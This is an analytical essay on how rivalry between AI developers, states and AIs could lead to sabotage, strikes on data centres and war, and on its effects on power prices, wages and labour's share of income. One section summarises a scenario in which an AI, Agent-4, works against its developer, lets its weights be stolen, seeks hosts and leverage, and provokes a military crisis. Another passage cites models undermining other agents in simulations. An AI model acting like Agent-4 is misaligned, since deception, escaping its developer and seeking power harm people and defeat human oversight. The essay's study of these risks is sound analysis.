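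The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states care less about how much they trade today than about how much they expect to trade in future. A country that depends heavily on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue, but a strong reason to fight if it expects to lose them. Copeland uses this theory to explain Germany's choices in 1914 and Japan's in 1941.

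Suppose A earns 4 a year from trade with B, and a war would gain A 20 but end the trade. If the trade has a 90% chance each year of surviving into the next, A can expect 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 from it in total, ignoring discounting, so A keeps the peace. If the chance is 50%, A can expect only 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, so A attacks, even though it earns the same 4 from trade this year.

Copeland's theory is hard to test because historians have to infer expectations from what leaders wrote and did. Pessimistic expectations can also result from hostility instead of causing it. Japan expected to lose its oil largely because of other countries' reactions to its conquests. But the theory suggests that a threat to cut off supplies can be dangerous even if nobody carries it out. If two AIs each race to become self-sufficient so that the other can't coerce them, they also give each other reason to expect less trade.

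### Misreading a stockpile

A rival that only appears to be pulling ahead can provoke the same attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. They start sabotaging Chinese projects, and China retaliates.

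B can have reason to attack without being sure that A is a threat. Suppose A has bought a large stock of chips. If A plans to use them to outgrow B, B's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20% next year. If the chips are harmless, it will stay at 50%, and a war next year will still be worth 3 to B. If *s* is the probability that A plans to outgrow B, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *s*), or 3.7 − 2.7*s*. When *s* is above 26%, this is less than the 3 that B expects from attacking now, so B should attack even if it is almost three quarters sure that the chips are harmless.

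Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials although they had been watching China's AI industry for years. Much of the progress came from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A government that knows it missed one breakthrough may be quicker to assume that it is missing another. If each side also thinks that this suspicion is about to make the other attack, each has another reason to attack first.

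Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as its capabilities. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) infers from RAND research on preventive attack that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. In that research, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. But doubt can also restrain leaders, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, because they may not want to run great risks while the danger is unclear or far off.

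Hidden reserves, which prolong price wars, can therefore also make an attack more likely, because the rival may overestimate them.

### From hoarding to strikes on data centres

Hoarding chips to leave a rival short of them is expensive. If an AI could make the rival's chips fail instead, it might do the same damage with a few hacking attempts. But sabotage would go beyond economic competition, and the rival would then be free to retaliate with sabotage of its own.

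*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the steps of escalation that could follow. The lowest step is spying. The next is covert attacks, such as stealing a model or sabotaging its training, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Missile strikes on the same targets come after that. The highest step is attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

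Each step becomes more tempting when the less aggressive one before it stops working. A developer that discovers spies will tighten its security, and one that discovers sabotage will isolate its computers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security could therefore make a war more violent while making theft and sabotage rarer.

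*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some present AI models went beyond fair competition in contained simulations, undermining other agents to gain an advantage.

A contest over AI could also worsen a dispute over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Taiwan has chip factories, so the United States and China would both have more at stake there if they thought chips would decide which of them dominated.

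Data centres have already become military targets. During the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the sites were still offline months later (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The drone attacks show that a country with cheap drones can disable a large data centre for months, but all of these attacks were part of a war between states, so they aren't evidence that AI rivalry leads to violence.

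### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a war. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of its AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a government that foresaw this would not start such a project. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

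Hendrycks and colleagues think a government would struggle to protect such a project. Above-ground data centres can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers might still get in. They therefore suggest that rivals formally agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, announce which projects they would attack, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

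In the example of A and B, reliable sabotage could replace war. If B could keep its chance at 50% next year by sabotaging A's project, it would have less reason to attack today. Suppose sabotage costs nothing and works with probability *r*. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 2.7*r* to B, which exceeds 3 only if *r* is above 74%. Sabotage that works half the time would not be enough, and it might encourage A to retaliate.

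Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would be reliable. A developer could move its training to another site or rebuild what it lost. The threat of sabotage might also not be credible, because the victim could retaliate with something worse. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

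Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress comes in small steps. No single step may seem worth a war, and a state could reach superintelligence without crossing a clear line. A defender of the proposal commented under their article that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be such a line, and that the research would take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. However, a laboratory might hand over its research to AIs one task at a time, which could blur the line.

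An agreement could establish in advance what would bring an attack. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But a state would have to accept the moratorium or risk an attack, so the arrangement depends on its members agreeing about the danger.

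In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Under MAIM, both sides would have to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

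*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the same contrast with a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates that a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 12 when π is 90%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. In the model's AI race, by contrast, "preemption" means being first to deploy a dangerous AI. Holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because nobody has a second strike to threaten. A larger possible disaster therefore does nothing to discourage deployment.

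Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI and make their societies better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Making the industry resilient is nearly the opposite of agreeing to leave data centres exposed. In the model, resilience lowers B's chance of success today, while exposure preserves its chance next year. Either can remove the reason to attack now, but a government can't easily pursue both.

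The choice depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, in many uneven steps, so that neither side is ever about to lose everything. That resembles the six-year decline in the example, in which B never attacks. If a lead could become decisive within months, B would still have a reason to attack, whatever A had promised.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten sabotage even without MAIM, and that its measures could turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM invents a new danger, but it doesn't show that the measures would work in time.

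Nuclear weapons may make this problem less urgent for states. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic lead from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems offline. If B has a secure arsenal, it won't necessarily lose everything when a rival outgrows it, so it has less reason to attack early. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a leader who wrongly believed the arsenal was about to become useless might attack anyway.

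### Goldstein's three causes of war, with AIs on both sides

Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask whether humanity might go to war with AIs of roughly human ability, and finds three causes of war that would be unusually strong. Two AIs would face versions of all three, but not to the same degree.

The first cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. If both sides think they have an even chance, each expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the resources by fighting, so both would do better with an even split. If one side thinks it has a 70% chance and the other thinks it has 60%, they expect 56% and 48%. These add up to 104%, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

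Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree in this way because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fight, nobody can read its plans from its code, and no such war has ever happened. People may also assume that an AI can't be a serious opponent. Two AIs would probably not make that last mistake. They would think at similar speeds, and if they could inspect each other, they might agree on the odds. But they would have no past wars to learn from either, and an AI with a new weapon would often have reason to hide it.

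The second cause, shifts in power, could be worse between AIs. Goldstein worries that an AI might gain new abilities suddenly as its developers scale it up or as it improves itself. Humans facing an AI usually know which side is rising, but with two AIs, either might make the next jump, so each could fear becoming the weaker side. The balance wouldn't change if both grew at the same rate, but neither could count on that.

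Some deals would shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are deals over an AI's right to improve itself and over a switch that lets humans turn it off. Between two AIs, the equivalent is a deal over chips, since the AI that gets more of them can grow faster and demand more next time. It would be safer to hand over something worth the same amount of money that didn't help either AI grow.

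The third cause is a lack of obvious limits once a war starts. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies build that confidence on shared boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, and each has civilians it wants to protect. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would have enough in common to do this, because an AI may have no cities, territory or civilians. Two AIs would have more in common. Both would need chips and electricity, so they could agree to spare data centres or to fight only with software.

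These limits may not protect people. A germ can't infect a computer, so two AIs that didn't care about humans would have little reason of their own to ban biological weapons. Many data centres are also in or near cities. Goldstein mentions that in 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested publishing "price lists" of what an attacker would lose for each act of war. An AI's list could match each human city to one of its rival's computing clusters, but only if the AI or its owner valued the city.

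### A scenario of rival AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes one way a contest for computing power could lead to a military attack and then a deal. The story is set mostly in 2027 and involves both AIs with their own goals and an AI that serves its owners. An American company discovers that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy joins forces with China's leading AI, which becomes Deep-2. The United States shuts Agent-4 down and puts its resources behind Elara-3, an AI that sides with humans.

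Agent-4 no longer has much computing power, so it looks for hosts. It publishes its weights online and contacts leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States if they run it in their data centres.

The American government threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers 15% of America's AI computing power to governments that agree to inspections and use Elara-3 instead. Close allies get limited votes on major decisions. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil, Russia and Iran, refuse and start using Agent-4.

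The host countries still expect the United States to leave them behind, because it has far more chips. They and the Americans attack each other's computers, and some host countries let Agent-4 control their weapons. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10%. But they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they try to provoke a crisis while they still have some leverage. They are in B's position in the example, except that they risk much less by fighting than B did.

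In December 2027 Iranian drones strike an Elara-3 data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have most of space. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would get the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

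The three AIs build a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. In public it enforces a treaty on AI weapons, and most governments never learn about the division of space. It must run on new chips that can run nothing else and take almost a year to make. Governments keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power shut down for the first few months, then bring it back gradually as inspection improves and the new chips arrive.

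| Turn in the scenario | Kind of act | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 offers its services in return for computing power | Competition, helped by deception | Governments fear American dominance more than a suspect AI |
| The United States threatens hosts with trade restrictions | Economic coercion | Some hosts value an AI they control more than American trade |
| It offers other countries computing power | Economic conflict, to deny Agent-4 hosts | Inspectors can recognise Agent-4 on a server |
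| Both sides hack each other | Sabotage | Agent-4 is the better hacker |
| Drones strike the data centre | Kinetic conflict | Waiting will leave Agent-4 and its hosts hopelessly behind |
| The AIs divide space | Bargain | Elara-3's side dreads war far more than the others do |
| They build Consensus-1 | Joint enforcement | The AIs can give it goals that all three trust |

The division is much better for Agent-4 and Deep-2 than their strength would suggest. If they had a 10% chance of winning a war, Elara-3's side could expect to get 90% of space by fighting, before counting the harm the war would do. That side would accept 25% only if it thought the war would be as bad as losing 65% of space. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the destruction a war would cause and the human side's greater fear of losing everything. That may be realistic if the war would kill billions. It also means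 that an AI could gain a lot by making itself more dangerous to humans, even without becoming more likely to win.

The scenario's contributors have doubts about it. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheavals and a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Kokotajlo suggests the United States might instead have ignored the threats and won the race, or a third world war might have broken out. The main author, named only as Steven, is more hopeful than the rest of the team about making AIs safe, and says it is very uncertain whether inspectors could recognise a disguised Agent-4.

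Steven also borrowed Consensus-1 from the group's earlier scenario after two other endings ran into problems. Steven isn't sure whether this reveals something about the world or just a lack of imagination. The deal could break down at any time, and Steven finds it hard to say whether that is more likely than success. The version where it holds was easier to write. In the version where it fails, Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to take over and a world war follows.

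## What the rivalry does to prices, wages and incomes

Even a nonviolent contest between AIs would affect people who had no part in it. It could raise the prices of things they need, change their wages, leave them to pay a failed rival's bills and determine who gets most of the income.

Much of what AI does to an economy would happen with only one AI, which would still use electricity and do people's jobs. Rivalry adds the effects of whatever AIs buy, sell or withhold because of each other. In the earlier example of denial, 30 units of extra demand raised an input's price by 43%. If the AI used 20 of those units and bought the other 10 only to keep them from its rival, the 20 it used would have raised the price by 29%, and the conflict would have added the other 14 percentage points.

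Ordinary competition can also raise prices without either company intending harm. Two companies racing to launch first may build data centres years earlier than a monopolist would, and other customers may pay more for electricity as a result.

The evidence from 2026 shows how data centres affect power prices and how employment is changing in jobs that AI can partly do. None of it measures conflict between AIs. To isolate the effect of that conflict, researchers would have to compare two periods in which AI was equally capable but rivals hoarded chips or power in only one.

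### Electricity, land and water

A new data centre pushes a household's electricity bill in two directions. It raises the wholesale price, because less efficient power stations have to run. But it also pays part of the cost of power lines and power stations, which is much the same however much electricity people use. A utility with $600 million of fixed costs that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year has to recover 6 cents on each. If a data centre buys another 2 billion, this drops to 5 cents. Households gain if the wholesale price rises by less than a cent.

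*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average from 2021 to 2025. It uses the running costs of more than 3,000 generating units to calculate the cheapest way of meeting demand in each hour, with and without data centres. By 2028 the increase could reach 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build the data centres they have proposed and use them heavily.

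Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill*, studied retail electricity prices from 2015 to 2024 and found instead that data centres lowered them. Companies may build data centres in states where power is already cheap, so a simple comparison of states would be misleading. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 federal plan to predict where data centres would be built. Companies later laid fibre-optic cable along those roads, and the plan should have little effect on power prices today. Doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5%, and the growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered them by about 6%.

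A Rutgers University study compared household bills in ZIP codes where a data centre had opened with bills elsewhere, then repeated the analysis for whole utility territories, the level at which regulators set rates (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). The Rutgers Bloustein School reports no statistically significant effect. One estimate was an extra 35 cents a month and another was a saving of about $2.

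The effect on prices is worse in PJM, a grid that covers much of the eastern United States. Its independent market monitor attributes 9% of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026 to existing and forecast data centres, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is $10.48 per 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $7 a month for a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours, if suppliers pass all of it on. The cost arose in auctions where PJM pays power stations to be available in later years. Data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions, or 46% of the total.

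In PJM's December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion total was due to expected demand from data centres that had not yet been built. This is the closest real parallel to an AI reserving power it never intends to use. A company that inflated its forecasts to shut out a rival would raise other customers' bills even if it never switched on a machine. The market monitor's figures contain no evidence that any company has done this.

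Households are starting to pay more for electricity. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania’s Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* that a typical customer of the utility PECO will pay about $8.91 more a month from December 2026. PECO blames rising demand and the closure of old power plants, and PJM says the demand comes mainly from data centres. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that retail electricity prices across the country rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy lists other causes, including disaster repairs and fuel prices. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centres to add only 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030.

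These findings conflict less than they seem to. The study that found falling prices ends in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity and new customers could share the cost of the grid. PJM has since run short of capacity. Rivals competing for power would be buying it when it was scarce, so what has happened in PJM is probably the better guide to how they would affect bills.

Unlike electricity, land is nearly fixed in supply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines make one good ever more cheaply while the supply of another, such as land, stays fixed. If rent rises by $1,000 a year per plot, a family that owns the plot it lives on is no worse off, because the rent on its land counts as part of its wealth. A tenant pays $1,000 more a year, which cheaper manufactured goods may not offset.

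Water is expensive to move, so a data centre that cools its machines by evaporation can strain one town's supply without affecting the next town's. Electronics are sold worldwide, so the memory shortage raised phone prices everywhere.

### The price of AI as a ceiling on pay

Competition for chips can also raise some people's wages by making the AI that could replace them more expensive. If an AI does a task with two hours on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $6 for it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) applies this to a whole economy and finds that while firms are switching to AI, workers it can replace earn exactly what the AI costs.

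If hoarding doubles the rent to $6 an hour, the ceiling rises to $12 per task, and someone who does ten of these tasks a day could earn up to $120 instead of $60. If the same contest raises daily living costs from $50 to $60, a worker earning the maximum still comes out ahead, but a pensioner on a fixed income with the same costs is $10 a day worse off.

The higher ceiling lasts only as long as the shortage. If new factories bring the rent down to $1.50 an hour, the ceiling falls to $3 a task and the worker can earn at most $30 a day, which no longer covers even the original living costs. Better software also lowers the ceiling. If an AI needs half an hour of chip time per task instead of two hours, the ceiling falls to $1.50 a task at the original rent.

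A price war over customers also lowers the ceiling on wages. If two AIs each sell the task for $4 to ruin the other, employers will pay a person at most $4 for it, even though it costs each AI $6. Rivalry therefore props up the pay of replaceable workers when AIs fight over chips and depresses it when they fight over customers, and they could easily fight over both at once.

### How wages could fall below the cost of living

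The ceiling applies only to work that an AI can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the rest of the economy as well. They rank human tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and let machines do every task below a rising threshold. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Adding machines raises wages, because the remaining human tasks are worth more when machines do more of the others. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether the stock of machines grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

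With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage *w* while labour is scarce is

*w* = 0.5 × (1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)²

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the amount of capital, mostly machines, per worker. The first row of the table is their starting point, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
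|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 82% | 9.2 | 4.75 | 1.44 |
| 61% | 2.3 | 1.59 | 0.78 |

If automation jumps to 82% with no new machines, output rises by 31% but the wage falls by almost two thirds. Doubling the number of machines restores the wage to its earlier level.

In the last row, rivals hoard half of the original machines and leave them idle. Each working machine earns more than twice as much as before, but the wage falls by 45%. Most people in this economy do work that machines can't, and that work is worth less when fewer machines are running. Hoarding chips would therefore help workers who compete directly with AI and hurt those whose work complements it.

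Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

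Wages can collapse without leaving people destitute if goods also become very cheap. The danger is greater when necessities depend on something in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input to their model, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of all income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, and people and machines become interchangeable at the margin after about 25 years.

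From then on, if the number of workers and machines combined grows tenfold, wages fall by about 21% and the rent on the fixed input rises about eightfold. A worker who used to spend a tenth of their pay on land would need all of it to rent the same plot. AIs competing to build more machines would make this happen sooner.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about workers' share of income. In this model, AI eventually takes over all the work essential to growth, such as producing energy. People may still do other work, such as hospitality, but nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Because computing power keeps growing while human labour doesn't, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could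 one day perform 10⁵⁴. At those figures, all human brains together would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the world's computing power.

Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI. Suppose 1,000 people with typical skills used to produce $100,000 worth of goods a day. They could produce the same amount in a zone without AI. If their work in the AI economy were worth only $80,000 a day, moving them would raise total output by $20,000, so a competitive economy would move them. They would stay in the AI economy only if their work there were worth at least $100,000. Workers in a competitive economy earn what their work is worth, so they would earn at least $100,000 in either place.

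The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand those supplies. Even if it didn't, on his account, the total income from wages and land would rise, and people would receive it because they own the land as well as their labour. That wouldn't help tenants, and it would no longer hold if AIs bought the land.

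Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, when workers today already live with partial automation and the rest of the transition might make them worse off. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

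Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow fast enough for full automation to arrive soon. Yearly gains in ordinary processors' performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. In one analysis of computer-vision tasks, people remained cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the supply of AI chips is still growing rapidly, so the slowdown in ordinary processors has not yet held AI back much.

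Hoarding could also affect how suddenly wages change. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually when computing power is scarce, because firms automate a task only once they can spare the chips. When computing power is plentiful, a software breakthrough can abruptly cut wages in an occupation. A contest that kept chips scarce would therefore delay some of these losses, but workers could face several losses at once when the hoarded chips returned to the market.

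### Jobs and labour's share of income in 2026

The largest set of evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP for payroll continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

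Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Pay hardly changed, although the wage ceiling implies that it should fall. Firms may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary.

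Critics blamed other causes from the start, and economists at Google pointed to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They present the figures as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the change.

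Results from other countries are mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

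But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work, although workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave a job. The Logic reported that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025.

France's central bank reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but did not expect to lower their own prices much. Consumers may therefore see little of the savings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French treasury (DG Trésor)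 still considers the net effect uncertain.

Labour's share of American income has also fallen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says it was stable at about 60% of GDP for over a century. In December 2026, the International Business Times reported that a narrower measure, excluding the self-employed, was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two measures aren't comparable, and a rise in profits for any reason would lower both, so the record low doesn't show that AI is replacing workers.

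### When a rival fails

When a price war bankrupts an AI company, households, rather than the winner, can end up paying the costs a utility took on to serve it. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has yearly fixed costs of $600 million. It takes on another $200 million a year to serve a new data centre, but a competitor bankrupts the AI company before the site opens. The utility now has to recover $800 million from the same sales, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6. A household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month pays $14 more each month.

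The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, warned the grid operator PJM that if the data-centre industry suffers large losses, households that can't switch to another grid may have to pay for equipment built for data centres. The deposits and minimum payments that utilities have begun to ask for would leave more of the loss with AI companies and their lenders.

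Those lenders may include banks and pension funds, so a run on an AI company could cost people money even if they have never heard of it. Banks also use AI, and in a speech the Banque de France said this was already affecting financial stability. If many banks relied on one company's model, an attack on that company could interrupt services at all of them at once.

A price war can also leave customers with few alternatives to the surviving AI. Imagine a translation agency that buys AI translations at $4 a page for three years and lets its human translators go. The surviving AI then raises its price to $15. Human translators would do the work for $10, but few are left and training more takes years, so the agency has to pay $15. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make the shortage worse. The recent fall in hiring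 of young workers would also worsen it, since firms need juniors now to have experienced staff later.

### Owners and taxpayers

If labour's share keeps falling, people will depend more on what they own and on what governments give them. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power. Governments could tax that income to fund a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns.

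Conflict between AI companies could leave the government less money to share with households. Suppose two rivals would together make $100 billion a year in profit if they avoided conflict. A 25% tax on that profit could fund payments of $1,000 each to 25 million households. If the rivals instead use up the $100 billion by buying chips that sit idle and selling below cost, they have no profit to tax. Customers get cheap services for a while, and chipmakers, landowners and power companies earn more, but the government can't easily tax a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea.

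An AI acting for itself would keep its profits instead of paying them to human shareholders. Governments could try to tax it, but an AI that can run in any data centre could threaten to move. If several governments competed to host it, as in the scenario of Agent-4 and its host countries, they would probably offer it low taxes.

### Whether institutions would still need people

A government that can tax AI may have enough money to support everyone and still have less reason to do so. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. Pay makes up 60 of them, taxed at 30%, and other income makes up 40, taxed at 15%. The government collects 24 units, 75% of them from pay. AI then doubles output to 200 units, but pay falls to 30. At the same tax rates, revenue rises to 34.5 units, and only 26% of it comes from pay.

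Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people in large part because they depend on them. Citizens influence institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. States extended schooling and political rights partly because of this need. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments that needed educated workers helped create the conditions for democracy within two generations. If AI does the work, this indirect influence disappears, and votes and purchases may count for less too.

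Competition makes the process hard to resist. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 4% of revenue, and one of them spends another 5% of revenue on having people check its AI's decisions. It now loses 1% of revenue a year while its competitor still makes money. It can drop the checks or go out of business. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without anyone intending it or any AI seeking power. A war of attrition would add to the pressure, because every extra cost shortens the time a company can hold out. A government afraid of being outgrown might likewise spend money on chips that it would otherwise have spent on pensions.

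Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Making each AI loyal to its owner wouldn't prevent either outcome, since an AI loyal to a company would still replace that company's staff. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

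*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), one of the few direct critiques, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, institutions would still need them, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. AI has kept improving quickly through 2026, which weakens this objection but doesn't refute it.

A state can also look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. Norway earns a great deal from oil and saves much of the money in a public fund for its citizens, while many other oil-rich states are dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so strong institutions might also survive AI taking over most of the work if people secure their claims first. But Norway still depends on its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues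 describe.

Economists might reply that a small share of a huge economy is enough. If people kept only 1% of an economy 1,000 times as large as today's, they would have ten times what they have now. They would still live comfortably, though they would lose most of their influence over what the economy produced. But they would depend on courts and police to protect that 1%, and AIs might be running both by then.

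## Whether competition between AIs would protect people

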